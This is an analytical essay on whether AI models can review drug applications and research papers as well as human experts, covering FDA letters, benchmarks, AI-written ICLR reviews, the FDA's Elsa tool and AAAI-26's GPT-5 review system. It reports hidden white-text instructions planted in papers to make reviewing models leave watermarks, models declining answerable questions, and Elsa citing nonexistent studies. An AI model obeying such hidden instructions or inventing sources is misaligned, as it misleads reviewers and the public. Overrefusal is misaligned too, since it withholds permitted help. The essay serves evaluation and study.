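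Before 2025, outsiders mostly had to rely on what companies chose to announce. FDA researchers found in 2015 that when companies announced the agency's refusal to approve a drug, they left out 85% of its concerns about safety and efficacy. When the agency had asked for a new trial, companies did not mention the request roughly 40% of the time. Comparing a model's critique with a press release therefore means comparing it with a small and flattering selection of the agency's findings.

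### Scoring one critique

In an invented example, a refusal letter lists six deficiencies. A model that has read the application but not the letter lists 20 objections, and a grader judges that four of them match deficiencies in the letter. The grader also scores two other critiques against the same letter. One, which the model wrote about a different drug, matches two deficiencies. The other, by a second human expert, matches four.

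| Measure | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model's recall | 4 of 6 deficiencies | 67% |
| Model's precision | 4 of 20 objections | 20% |
| Generic baseline | 2 of 6 deficiencies | 33% |
| Second expert's recall | 4 of 6 deficiencies | 67% |

A recall of 67% means the company would have had warning of most of its problems, but a model can raise its recall just by listing more objections, and the low precision of 20% reflects this. That 20% is only a lower limit on the share of the model's points that were worth making, because the letter includes only concerns the agency still had at the end of the review.

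The generic baseline is 33%, so the model matched only two more deficiencies by reading the right application. With only one letter, this gain could be luck. If each deficiency independently had a one-in-three chance of matching a generic objection, a generic critique would match four or more of the six about 10% of the time. The same averages over 20 letters would practically rule out luck.

The second expert also missed two deficiencies, so the model's recall was no worse than a qualified person's. But the evaluator should also count the expert's objections. If the expert raised only eight and four of them matched, the expert's precision is 50%, and the company would much rather have the expert's list. The choice of expert also matters. A lone physician will probably miss problems with the drug's chemistry, so matching one physician is a lower standard than matching a second FDA team.

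All four numbers depend on whether the grader lets a vague objection match a precise one. A lenient or strict rule can work if the evaluator writes it down in advance and applies it to every critique, including the one about the wrong drug. A lenient rule usually helps that critique most, because vague objections fit many letters.

Recall also counts all six deficiencies equally. Five of them might take the company a month to fix, while the sixth requires a new trial that will delay the drug by years. A model that finds only the first five still has a recall of 83%.

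### How far stock objections go

Real letters often cite the same kinds of problems, so the generic baseline is high. *Behind the Rejections* (2025), by The FDA Group, a consultancy that helps companies prepare for inspections, counts the problems in the 89 letters about unapproved products. Fifty letters (56%) cite problems from facility inspections, 42 (47%) cite product quality, and 29 (33%) cite clinical or statistical failures. Many letters cite more than one kind.

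A program could respond to every application with the same three sentences: inspectors will find problems at the factory, the product-quality data are incomplete, and the clinical evidence is inadequate. Over the 89 letters it would make 267 objections. If the grader matches by broad category, 121 of them would be correct, a precision of 45%, which is more than twice that of the model in the invented example. The program would also catch every instance of all three problems without reading any of the applications. A score based on broad categories is therefore almost no evidence of skill.

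Matches on factory problems are especially suspect because reviewers learn about these problems from inspectors. In many cases, the company has already replied to the inspectors' findings and the agency considers the reply inadequate. None of this is in the application when the company submits it, so a model that correctly predicts factory problems from the application alone is guessing from the base rate. Evaluators should either leave facility findings out of the score or give the model the inspection records.

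The FDA Group reports that the agency has blacked out nearly all the details in the letters' product quality sections, so a grader often can't tell whether the model found the agency's actual objection or another one on the same subject. The usable part of the answer key is mostly the clinical and statistical findings, which appear in only 29 of the 89 letters.

### Tests of reading regulatory documents

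Reviewers have to get the facts right before they criticise anything, and several researchers have tested whether models can do this. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Performance in FDA Regulatory Science* had three models extract information from the FDA's reviews of antibiotics for complicated urinary tract infections. Two investigators checked 324 responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro was correct 66.7% of the time, ChatGPT-4o 51.9% and DeepSeek R1 37.0%, and the most common error was fabricated information. Short, direct prompts produced more correct answers than detailed ones that referred to official guidance (59.3% against 44.4%). These models are now well out of date, but the results show that fluent regulatory prose from models of that period often contained factual errors.

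FDA staff who compare proposed generic drugs with the approved originals helped design a larger test, *FDARxBench* (Xiong, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). A language model wrote questions about 700 drug labels, and three FDA reviewers rated a sample of 50 for relevance. After filtering, 17,223 questions remained. Some need a fact from one section of the label, and others need facts from two. A third group is about something the label doesn't mention, so the model should decline to answer. The table gives the average accuracy of ten models, including GPT-5.2 and a version of Claude Opus, on the answerable questions.

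| What the model received | One-section questions | Two-section questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The question alone | 22% | 34% |
| The whole label | 53% | 40% |
| Only the relevant passages | 79% | 74% |

The models did far better when someone had found the right passages for them. This matters for drug review because an application is many times longer than a label, which averages about 7,700 tokens (pieces of words). Newer models handle long documents better, so these percentages probably understate what the best models can do today.

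The question-only condition is meant to detect contamination. If a model can answer without the label, it is using something it learned in training or guessing well. GPT-5.1 got 52% of the two-section questions right without the label and 46% with it. Excessive caution may explain the lower score, since Xiong and colleagues found that leading models declined to answer nearly all the unanswerable questions but also too many that had answers. Anyone who tested GPT-5.1 only with the label might have assumed that it got all its correct answers by reading the label, when it could have produced some of them without it.

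The test contains no critiques, but it shows that FDA reviewers can agree on what is relevant to their work. Pairs of reviewers agreed 88% of the time on which of the 50 sample questions were worth keeping.

### Tests of criticism

Shin, Bhat and Ramanathan (2025), in *Large Language Models for Clinical Trial Protocol Assessments*, came closer to a regulator's critique. The University at Buffalo researchers gave GPT-4o the plans for 15 clinical trials, in document sets with a median length of 178 pages, and told it to act as an FDA expert with 20 years' experience. It first had to extract basic facts such as the sample size and the main outcome, and 95% of its answers agreed with the documents. In one error, it placed a US trial in Japan because the participants were of Japanese descent.

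GPT-4o then assessed each trial's statistical analysis plan, in which the investigators commit in advance to how they will analyse the results, against the FDA's guidance on statistics. ChatGPT and another model, Grok 3, graded these assessments. Shin and colleagues added Grok to reduce the bias of a model marking its own work, but two language models may well share a preference for clear, orderly text. The grading covered whether the assessment identified the main outcome, described the statistical methods correctly, checked compliance with the guidance and was clinically interpretable. An assessment could meet most of these criteria without finding a flaw, and nobody compared the assessments with FDA reviewers' views of the same plans. The study is therefore decent evidence that a 2024 model could summarise a long protocol, but it tells us very little about whether the model could criticise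 one.

OpenAI's LifeSciBench, released on 17 June 2026, uses human experts more heavily. *LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, describes 750 tasks written by 173 scientists with doctorates and industry experience. Each task has a marking scheme of about 25 criteria, and a response passes if it earns at least 70% of the points. GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI built for the life sciences, did best of the five models.

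| Model | Average score | Tasks passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-Rosalind | 57.6% | 36.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.9% | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.5% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.9% | 20.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 39.9% | 13.0% |

GPT-Rosalind performed better on the work that most resembles a regulator's. According to OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026), it passed 57.7% of the tasks on translation (working out what laboratory evidence implies for patients). But its pass rate fell from 45.1% on text-only tasks to 28.1% on tasks with attached files or links, and a drug application consists mostly of attached files.

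On 109 tasks, GPT-Rosalind earned at least half the points on average but passed in fewer than a fifth of its attempts. Liu and colleagues suggest that in such cases a model finds much of the relevant evidence but misses an essential constraint or fails to turn its reasoning into a usable decision. For the same reasons, a critique can have good recall and still be wrong about whether to approve the drug.

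The scores can't show that the models match experts, because Liu and colleagues report no human score on the same tasks. A score of 36.1% is excellent if a typical specialist would pass 30%, but poor if a specialist would pass 90%. The study also allowed unrestricted web browsing, and OpenAI built the test and made three of the five models.

Vellum, a company that sells tools for building AI products, has published newer figures of 60.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 59.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but does not specify whether these are average scores or pass rates. The best models have barely improved since GPT-Rosalind if the figures are averages, but have improved a lot if they are pass rates.

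### A gene therapy under questioning

OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* prints in full a LifeSciBench task that is almost exactly a drug reviewer's job. In the task, an imaginary company has a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease in which boys lose muscle because they lack the protein dystrophin. The therapy makes the body produce a shortened version of the protein. The company wants accelerated approval, which lets the FDA approve a drug based on a surrogate, a laboratory measure that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. Its surrogate is the amount of shortened dystrophin in the muscle. The user asks where the FDA or a sceptical reviewer would say the evidence fails.

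The evidence comes from 12 boys aged four to seven. After 12 weeks, their muscle samples contained shortened dystrophin at an average of 38% of the healthy level, and a separate staining test showed a signal in 75–95% of muscle fibres. After 48 weeks, their scores on a movement test had risen by 1.4 points, while scores in a published group of untreated boys had fallen by 0.6.

OpenAI prints an impressive critique without naming the model that wrote it. According to the critique, the antibody in the 38% measurement attaches to a part of dystrophin that the natural and shortened versions share, so the test can't cleanly separate the two. The staining test's antibody instead targets the end that the shortened version lacks, so its signal may come from natural dystrophin that some patients' fibres still make. Two further objections are that boys of this age often gain movement skills anyway,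 and that shortened dystrophin at 38% of the normal amount may not provide 38% of normal function.

The marking scheme has six criteria worth 100 points in total. A generic critique would mention the small sample, the lack of a proper control group and the short follow-up. These points fall under criteria worth 8, 12 and 15 marks, each of which also covers other things, so a generic critique could earn at most 35 marks, well below a pass. Earning the other 65 requires knowledge of the assays, the protein and the disease. If the model's critique earns most of the marks, generic criticism can't explain its score.

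However, the scheme has no penalty for extra objections, so it measures something like recall and ignores precision. It also can't reward points its writer didn't think of. For example, none of the six criteria covers the fault in the staining test, though this is arguably the most damaging point in the critique.

The task is also easier than the real job. The user has reduced the evidence to a page and chosen details that reveal the flaws, such as the exact antibody used in each test. The user also assumes that the evidence has gaps, so the model doesn't have to consider whether it might be good enough. The controversy over shortened dystrophin is public, and the user tells the model to assume what is known from similar products up to the end of 2025, so a model with a search tool could find much of the argument already published.

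### A consultant's judgment as the answer key

*Can AI Replace a Consultant?* (2026), by Innolitics, a firm that sells regulatory advice, uses a consultant's opinion as the answer key. It covers decisions about medical-device software, not critiques of drug applications. Each question describes a client's situation and offers four plausible courses of action. In a harder version, the model writes a recommendation and three AI judges compare it with the consultant's.

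The best unmodified model agreed with the consultant on just under three-quarters of the 172 multiple-choice questions that the firm kept out of its training data. All 22 models were right on 69 questions, and all 22 were wrong on 31. A majority vote of the models scored 66%, worse than the best model alone, because the models tend to make the same mistakes.

Innolitics concludes that the models have learned the industry's published advice and that this advice is too cautious. But the same pattern would appear if the consultant held some unusual opinions. One question was how many cases a company needs to validate several imaging algorithms. The consultant would start with about 250, based on precedent. Most models would calculate the number from a statistical plan, and many statisticians would agree with that approach. The consultant is stricter on another question, and would require every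 doctor who reads images in a certain study to be board certified, while the models would accept other qualifications. The firm would need to know what the FDA did in similar situations to find out who is right.

The test also didn't include a second human's answers for comparison. Innolitics suspects that much of the industry would score closer to the models than to its own answer key. If so, another experienced consultant might also agree with this one about three-quarters of the time. Further training on the consultant's positions, called fine-tuning, raised the best multiple-choice score to 83%, so at least some of the original gap probably came from a lack of information about one person's preferences.

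Innolitics estimates that a typical project involves about 390 such decisions and calculates that a model with this accuracy has practically no chance of getting them all right. The arithmetic is correct, but by the same calculation, a human expert who is right 99% of the time would complete a flawless project only about 2% of the time. Real projects succeed because people notice and correct mistakes along the way.

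### Flaws that don't justify refusal

Every drug application has flaws, and the FDA records them and still approves many of the drugs. In 2014 it reviewed nintedanib, a drug for a fatal scarring disease of the lungs. Reviewers noted that a long study in monkeys had failed to find a dose without adverse effects, that one of the three main trials had no independent check on reported flare-ups, and that nobody knew how large an effect on lung capacity had to be to matter to patients. They recommended approval. The agency also found problems with the statistics, design and conduct of some trials of the diabetes drug dulaglutide, and addressed them in the wording of the label.

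A model could have listed all of these weaknesses correctly and still been wrong to recommend refusal. To decide, a reviewer has to weigh each flaw against the severity of the disease, the other treatments available, the size of the benefit and what the law requires. Experts with the same evidence can disagree about this. In June 2014 the FDA's outside advisers voted 11 to 2 to delay approval of the cancer drug olaparib. The agency's reviewers later recommended accelerated approval for a different use, based on a trial in which 34% of patients responded. The trial had no control group, which is a fair criticism, but the drug was still approved for that use.

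A test of the model has to include approved applications, because refusal letters alone can't show whether it objects too much. If the agency refuses 25 of 100 applications, a model that always recommends refusal would get a perfect score for its decisions on those 25 but be wrong on the other 75.

### What a clean comparison would require

A brief search of preprints in late 2026 found no blinded comparison of models' full critiques with FDA letters on applications decided after the models were trained. A journal may have published one, and drug companies may have run their own without publishing the results. Such a comparison would be hard to do.

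Outsiders can't obtain the applications. The letters are public in part, but the patient data and manufacturing details behind them belong to the companies. An evaluator could assemble a substitute from trial registries and journal articles, but the model would be reviewing a different and much smaller file than the agency did. Companies can run the test on their own applications, but those with favorable results may be more likely to publish them.

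Each letter is a fair test only of models trained before it came out, so contamination gets worse as developers release new models every few months. The first batch is especially risky because the agency later approved all those products, and it routinely publishes its reviews of approved drugs. A model can fairly use earlier letters on similar drugs, as human reviewers do, but it shouldn't have been trained on the findings for the application it is reviewing. To check whether it has, an evaluator can borrow the question-only condition from FDARxBench by giving the model the drug's name but no documents and measuring how much of the letter it reproduces.

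Evaluators can avoid published answers by planting the flaws themselves. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) did this with statistical programs that predict what will happen to patients. The researchers hid flaws in 24 such programs and let a language model query them without telling it which ones were faulty. It found the flaw in 96% of runs, and the only flaw it never found was the smallest of its type. But the flaws were large and of three kinds that the researchers had announced. When the language model reported other, unexpected relationships, only about one in nine held up in later patients, roughly twice the rate for pairs picked at random. A model can therefore find most planted flaws and still produce many false leads. Flaws planted in a drug application would likewise be limited to mistakes that someone had thought to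 plant.

A test that settled the matter would combine these methods:

1. The FDA or a group of companies supplies complete applications, some that the agency went on to refuse and some that it approved, all with decisions and first publication after the model's training ended.
2. The evaluators switch off web search. They ask the model for up to ten objections in order of importance, and for the probability that the agency will refuse.
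3. A second team of experienced reviewers, covering the same specialties as the agency's, does the same job from the same files.
4. An editor puts all the critiques into one format. Former FDA reviewers who don't know which is which then match them to the letters under written rules, and judge whether the unmatched objections are sound.
5. The evaluators also score each critique against letters about other drugs of the same type, to obtain the generic baseline.

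Fifty refusal letters with six deficiencies each would provide 300 deficiencies. If these were independent, a recall of 67% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. The margin would be somewhat wider in practice because deficiencies in the same letter tend to be correlated. The FDA is the obvious choice to run the test because it has all the files and already gives its staff an internal AI tool, Elsa.

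The model would match the second team only if it beat the generic baseline by as much as the team did, with a similar share of sound objections, and predicted the agency's decisions about as well. If it matched the team on objections but not on decisions, companies would still have good reason to check their applications with it before filing, but the agency could not use it to replace the official who signs the decision.

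## Reviewers and regulators who already use models

People already give review work to models, without a clean comparison between models and expert reviewers. In autumn 2025, many referees at a large machine-learning conference seem to have submitted model-written reviews, and most of the FDA's staff use Elsa, the agency's internal AI tool. Anyone who thinks models match expert reviewers can cite both cases, since busy specialists would presumably stop using a tool that did bad work.

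People may keep using a model because its output is as good as an expert's. They may also use it because its output is worse but good enough for the purpose, such as a rough summary for a reader deciding which report to open, or because its output is poor and nobody checks. Only the first reason directly supports the premise that a model's review is as good as an expert's, and which reason applies can't be inferred from the number of users.

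### The ICLR 2026 reviews

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main venues for AI research, received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 meeting. Its 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, which are public. In November 2025, after authors complained about reviews that seemed machine-written, including one with 40 questions, the researcher Graham Neubig offered a bounty to anyone who would analyse all the reviews. Pangram Labs, which sells AI-detection software, took up the offer. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reported that 15,899 reviews, or 21%, were fully AI-generated and that over half involved AI in some way.

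Pangram's detector is itself a model, trained on a large collection of human texts and AI-written counterparts to tell the two apart. The version Emi used on the reviews, EditLens, also estimates how heavily a model has edited a text. It learned to do this from examples of how far edited texts differed from their human originals. It assigns each review to one of five categories: fully human-written, lightly AI-edited, moderately AI-edited, heavily AI-edited, or fully AI-generated.

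To estimate the error rate, Emi ran EditLens on ICLR's reviews from 2022, which people wrote before ChatGPT existed. It wrongly classed about 1 in 1,000 as lightly edited, 1 in 5,000 as moderately edited and 1 in 10,000 as heavily edited, and none as fully AI-generated. NeurIPS, another large AI conference, reports that internal and external audits found Pangram's false positive rate to be below 0.1%. Even at 0.1%, the detector would wrongly flag about 76 of ICLR's reviews if people had written them all unaided, so mistakes about purely human writing can't explain the 15,899.

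The 2022 reviews, however, include none with mixed authorship, so they can't be used to test it. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested it directly in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*. They took conference reviews from 2017 or earlier and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three other models produce versions with different amounts of human input. The table gives the share of each kind that Pangram labelled "AI" rather than "Mixed" or "Human".

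| How the review came about | Labelled "AI" |
| --- | --- |
| A person wrote it unaided | 0% |
| A person wrote it and a model polished the language | 3.1% |
| A model expanded a person's main points | 92.6% |
| A model wrote it from the paper and the conference's guidelines | 97.0% |

Polishing alone can't explain Emi's result. If people had written every ICLR review and then had a model polish it, an error rate of 3.1% would wrongly flag about 2,400, far fewer than 15,899. Expansion is a bigger problem. A referee who reads the paper, notes five objections and has a model write them up has done the judging, but Pangram would nearly always label the result as AI. Saha and colleagues therefore think the 21% probably includes many reviews of mixed authorship.

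Referees may not know how much of their reviewing they have handed over to a model. Saha and colleagues found that a model asked only to polish a review sometimes added new content, especially if the user attached the paper or forgot to say that the content should stay the same. A referee who doesn't reread the result could submit objections they never thought of.

Emi argues that many referees did let AI judge the papers for them. On average, scores were higher in reviews where the detector found more AI involvement. If referees had used models only to phrase their own opinions, Emi would expect the scores to be about the same. This is suggestive, but referees who rely on AI might have given higher scores anyway. For example, they may know less about the topic and so give the authors the benefit of the doubt.

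The count also doesn't measure how good the reviews were. Emi describes the AI-generated ones as long and padded, with shallow requests for a larger test set or more experiments much like those already in the paper. Such requests are close to the generic baseline. But this is the impression of a company that sells detection, and Emi agrees that AI often gives helpful feedback.

ICLR had set rules in advance that required reviewers to disclose any use of a language model and made them responsible for what they submitted. When the complaints began, it warned that it could reject the papers of reviewers who posted false claims or invented references. The organisers ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs, the researchers who oversee groups of submissions, which reviews both had flagged as entirely AI-generated. The area chairs treated this as one sign of a possible low-quality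 review, and ICLR said it would remove repeat offenders from its pool of reviewers. It did not want to punish reviewers with reasonable judgments just for using a model to help with the writing.

That policy puts quality ahead of authorship, which seems right. But ICLR did not report in its retrospective how many reviews both detectors had flagged, or how many of those the area chairs considered poor. (AAAI-26, another AI conference, openly commissioned an AI review of every paper, which makes quality much easier to study.)

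### Why people submit reviews that are worse than their own

A referee gets little personal benefit from writing a good review. The work is usually unpaid, the deadline is fixed, and most of the benefit goes to authors and readers. A referee will tend to let a model write the review if:

value of the time saved > chance of getting caught × penalty + value the referee places on doing the job properly

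Suppose a referee has four reviews to write, and a model cuts the time for each from four hours to half an hour. If the referee values an hour at $50, the 14 hours saved are worth $700. A 2% chance of a penalty that the referee would pay $10,000 to avoid has an expected cost of $200, so the referee will use the model unless doing the job properly is worth at least $500 to them. The quality of the model's reviews affects this choice only to the extent that somebody might catch bad work or the referee would feel bad about it. The night before the deadline, an hour may be worth $100, and the temptation is much stronger.

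The chance of getting caught is low partly because the people best placed to complain often have no reason to. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) suggests that authors are unlikely to report AI-generated reviews because those reviews are more likely to be positive. Area chairs have a different problem. Emi reports the economist Alex Imas's argument that judging the quality of an AI review takes as much effort as reviewing the paper. Imas also expects AI reviews to crowd out human judgment within a few review cycles because they are so much easier to produce.

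Organisers can make reviewers' use of models easier to detect. Saha and colleagues describe how ICML 2026, another machine-learning conference, hid instructions in white text in the submitted papers so that a model reading a paper would leave a covert watermark in its review. A watermark is stronger evidence of model use than writing style, but it doesn't show whether the review was any good.

Past evidence also suggests that people will use models in place of their own work even when the models do it less well. Saha and colleagues cite an estimate that AI had altered 6.5% to 16.9% of the review text at ICLR 2024 and three 2023 conferences, beyond simple improvements to the writing. Hardly anyone would say that the models of 2023 reviewed papers as well as experts did. The growth in AI use since then may reflect better models, but it could also reflect more submissions and more reviewers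 learning that they can get away with it.

### Elsa at the FDA

The FDA's use of models should be more informative than a conference's, because the FDA pays its reviewers and has several specialists and a senior official handle each application. On 8 May 2025, the FDA announced that it had completed its first pilot of generative AI for scientific reviewers. Jinzhong Liu, a deputy director in the agency's drug centre, said the technology had let him do in minutes review tasks that used to take three days.

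This is a striking report from someone who knows the work, but the law firm King & Spalding noted that the announcement gave no details of the pilot. The tasks could have involved difficult analysis or copying figures from one document to another. Liu's comparison also omits the time spent checking. The agency would still save almost two days if a reviewer needed a day to verify a draft that a model produced in ten minutes, but it would save nothing if verifying the draft meant redoing the original work.

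The FDA launched Elsa for all staff on 2 June 2025 and said they could use it to summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels and write code for databases. The agency was also using Elsa to speed up reviews of trial protocols and to choose which facilities to inspect. These tasks are real parts of a reviewer's job, but most of them prepare material for an expert's judgment. Summarising a drug's side effects well, for example, is a different task from deciding whether its benefits justify them.

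Use has grown quickly, although the published figures measure different things. In June 2025, the FDA's chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, said that about 6,000 employees used Elsa each week, according to RAPS's *FDA: If used for document libraries, Elsa cannot hallucinate* (2025). In December, the FDA said that more than 70% of staff used it voluntarily. The agency also gave staff agentic AI, which can carry out a series of steps towards a goal, to help with complex tasks, including reviews of products before approval. In April 2026, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., testified that over 90% of FDA reviewers were using AI, the Washington Examiner reported, but he did not mention Elsa by name. These figures don't distinguish reviewers who use a model to tidy up meeting notes from those who use it to look for flaws in a trial.

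Some early users found Elsa unreliable. In July 2025, three current or former FDA employees told CNN that it had cited nonexistent studies or misrepresented real ones, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025). One of them said, "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable." Another employee, quoted by Futurism, complained of wasting a lot of extra time because the tool required vigilance. In NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’*, an employee reported asking Elsa for a reference in a statute and getting a broken link.

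The health department, which oversees the FDA, replied that CNN had taken the agency's information out of context and relied on disgruntled former employees and people who had never used the current version. Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA’s Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff*, also found employees who considered Elsa accurate and helpful. A few interviews on either side can't establish how often Elsa was wrong. The first version ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and the agency has since switched to Google's Gemini, so these reports are also poor evidence about the current tool.

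Walsh told RAPS that Elsa couldn't invent material when it was working from a document library and had to cite its sources, but that otherwise it could, like any other language model. Requiring citations makes invented studies easier to prevent and spot, but it doesn't guarantee that a summary is faithful to the document it cites. The complaints included misrepresentation of real research.

The FDA has consistently said that people make the decisions. In June 2025, a spokesperson told McKay (*FDA's AI Launch Raises Training And Accuracy Concerns*, 2025) that the experts who use Elsa "retain full responsibility" for verifying information before any regulatory decision. In May 2026, the FDA launched Elsa 4.0, which can analyse data, draft documents and run agents that staff set up. The agency had merged more than 40 sources of application and other data into one platform and begun connecting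 Elsa to it, so that staff would no longer have to upload documents to each chat. The FDA said that human experts verify all inputs, analysis and use of the output.

A rule that experts must verify everything doesn't show how carefully they do it. Gail Javitt, a lawyer whom McKay interviewed, pointed to the risk of automation bias, meaning too much trust in a computer's answer. The FDA itself has warned doctors about this. Another lawyer, Susan Lee, asked how much human oversight is needed for a decision to be the agency's rather than Elsa's. Even the official who signs the decision might not notice that an objection is missing from the draft.

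Checking also takes staff time, and the agency is short of staff. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, reported in November that the agency was still recovering from a mass departure of staff the year before. A reviewer with twice as many files may use Elsa more because it has improved, or because they can't finish the work without it.

The people in charge of the policy have changed too. Walsh and Marty Makary, the commissioner who had championed Elsa, had both left by July 2026. Acting commissioner Kyle Diamantas said AI remained a top priority, but *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) quoted a specialist who found it unclear who was leading the work. The agency has since appointed a deputy commissioner for technology and AI, according to RAPS's *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI*. The FDA (2026) now calls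 AI "super intelligence" under a presidential order, but its November web page still describes the agency's systems as tools to help employees.

### When use is good evidence

Sustained use by specialists who can recognise a model's mistakes, and who suffer the consequences, is evidence of competence. An FDA statistician can tell a sound summary of a trial from a garbled one, and relying on a garbled one could waste a day's work and embarrass the statistician in front of colleagues. Walsh made a similar argument to RAPS, saying that the agency's staff know when something isn't right and that many people see a document before it goes out. Makary said in July 2025 that using Elsa was voluntary, and the agency was still describing it that way in December, months after the reports of invented studies. If Elsa usually wasted more time than it saved, many employees would presumably have stopped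 using it.

Continued use of a model is stronger evidence that its work is good when the users would be likely to drop a bad model. Suppose any group has an 80% chance of continuing to use a model whose work is good. If the work is poor, the chance might be 60% for unpaid referees whom nobody checks, but only 10% for specialists who check the output and suffer from its errors. Someone who initially considers good and poor work equally likely should then put the probability of good work at 57% after learning that the referees kept using the model, but at 89% after learning that the specialists did. The inputs are invented, but the difference between the two groups is probably real.

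At the FDA, the argument is strongest for tasks where users quickly notice mistakes. A reviewer who clicks on a citation finds out at once whether the study exists. But if Elsa omits a serious flaw in a trial, the reviewer may never learn of it, and patients bear most of the harm. Continued use is therefore better evidence that Elsa can find and summarise documents than that it can judge a drug application.

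ICLR's authors may be better judges than its referees of whether a model's reviews are useful. Emi thinks most authors probably ask a language model to review their paper before they submit it. They know the paper well, and if they follow bad advice, they are the ones who waste a week on a pointless experiment. An author who does this for one paper after another probably finds the criticism useful. Still, criticism that arrives in five minutes for almost no money can be worth having even if a good colleague would do much better.

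### Records that would show the quality of the work

The FDA could count factual errors in its review documents, such as wrong patient numbers and citations of studies that don't exist, before and after staff adopted Elsa. The comparison would be hard to interpret because the agency lost many employees over the same period and kept changing the tool. The FDA would learn more by randomly assigning half of its review teams to get a new feature and counting the errors in both halves.

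Overturned decisions would also be informative. Supervisors sometimes reject a reviewer's recommendation, and the agency sometimes drops an objection after the company answers it. Michael Hinckle, a lawyer whom McKay interviewed, worries that companies could spend time and money on an issue that exists only because the software made a mistake. If that happens, dropped objections should be more common in reviews that used AI. But these records would reveal false objections more readily than missed flaws, because a company will contest a false objection but has no reason to complain about a flaw that the agency missed. Missed flaws may be discovered only when the agency has to add a warning or withdraw a drug, which can take years.

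Blind audits, in which senior reviewers redo a random sample of reviews without knowing which ones involved AI, could find errors sooner. If they audited 300 AI-assisted reviews and found no serious errors, the true rate of such errors would probably be below 1%. The FDA could also plant mistakes in some of Elsa's drafts, under controlled conditions, and count how many its staff catch. Catching 95 out of 100 would show that the human checks work, while catching only 40 would mean the agency relies on Elsa much more than its statements suggest. The FDA published no error rates or audit results when it announced Elsa 4.0, though it may well keep them internally.

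ICLR could run an audit more easily because its reviews are public. It could ask experienced area chairs to rate a few hundred reviews for accuracy and usefulness without seeing the detectors' labels, then compare the flagged reviews with the rest. The raters would also have to read the papers, since a confident, well-organised review can be wrong about what the authors did.

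## AI reviews of every paper at the AAAI-26 conference

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) gave one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review in the main track of its 2026 conference, alongside at least two human reviews. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) calls this the largest such deployment to date. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers built the system, what authors and reviewers thought of it, and how many planted flaws it found.

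### From PDF to finished review

The system ran on GPT-5, OpenAI's most capable model at the time. Biswas and colleagues had found that simply asking a model to review a paper doesn't produce a good review, so they split the job into stages.

A separate program first converted each PDF into plain text, with the equations in typesetting code and the tables properly laid out. In early tests, GPT-5 had misread equations and tables when it had only the PDF, so the later stages received both versions. GPT-5 then examined the paper five times, with different instructions each time:

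- **Story:** what problem the paper addresses, what gap it claims to fill, and whether the evidence supports its main claim.
- **Presentation:** whether a researcher could follow it easily.
- **Evaluations:** whether the datasets, measures, statistics and rival methods are adequate. GPT-5 could run Python code here.
- **Correctness:** whether the equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables are right, again with the option of running code.
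- **Significance:** how the work compares with closely related papers, which GPT-5 looked for on the web.

Each stage also received the results of the earlier ones. GPT-5 compiled everything into a draft with a summary, strengths, weaknesses and references. It then checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims, factual mistakes and incomplete citations, and wrote a final version.

In the significance stage, GPT-5 had instructions to disregard preprints, which are papers that no journal or conference has yet reviewed. This excludes some bad work, but AI researchers often post their results months before publication, so the system could easily miss that someone else had the same idea first.

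A second model, o4-mini, screened the finished reviews for offensive or biased content, missing sections and clues to the authors' identities. People then inspected every review it flagged. But o4-mini wasn't given the papers, so it couldn't have detected false statements about them. The main check on accuracy was GPT-5's rereading of its own draft.

The organisers separately checked for invented references. They ran 100 reviews containing 1,356 citations through a commercial detection tool, which marked ten citations as uncertain or fake. All ten cited works exist, although one citation named the wrong venue. This is a much better record than FDA staff described for the first version of Elsa, but it doesn't show that each work supports the point GPT-5 cited it for.

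According to AAAI's *Overview of the AI Review System*, the developers also tested the system on papers with adversarial content, such as hidden instructions to the model. In the live run, they first put 30% of the papers through the five main stages and looked over the results before continuing. The system finished all the reviews in less than 24 hours for under $1 per paper and less than $23,000 in total. OpenAI, a sponsor of the conference, donated the computing credits.

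### What the AI review could not do

AAAI (2025) announced before the pilot that the model would not give numerical ratings, decide whether to accept or reject papers, or replace any human reviewers. The senior committee members and area chairs who decide whether to accept a paper could read the AI review as soon as it was ready. Under AAAI's instructions, ordinary reviewers saw it only after the paper was rejected or once the authors were responding to all the reviews, so their original reviews were independent of it unless they had consulted a model of their own. Authors could reply to the AI review, but the system would not revise it. AAAI is revising the system for its 2027 conference, where the AI reviews still contain no ratings or recommendations.

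These limits removed a large part of the expert's job, since AAAI left subjective judgments, including the recommendation, to people. Some evidence suggests that GPT-5 would have made these judgments badly. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes a test in which six OpenAI models reviewed and scored 137 manuscripts from a 2017 computational linguistics conference. Four models accepted nearly every paper. GPT-5 and o3 accepted almost two-thirds, whereas the conference had accepted fewer than a quarter.

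The instructions gave no target acceptance rate, so part of the gap may reflect a poor guess about how selective the conference was. If the model ranks papers well, organisers could also easily correct its leniency by accepting only its top quarter, but the acceptance rates alone don't show how well it ranks them.

### The survey

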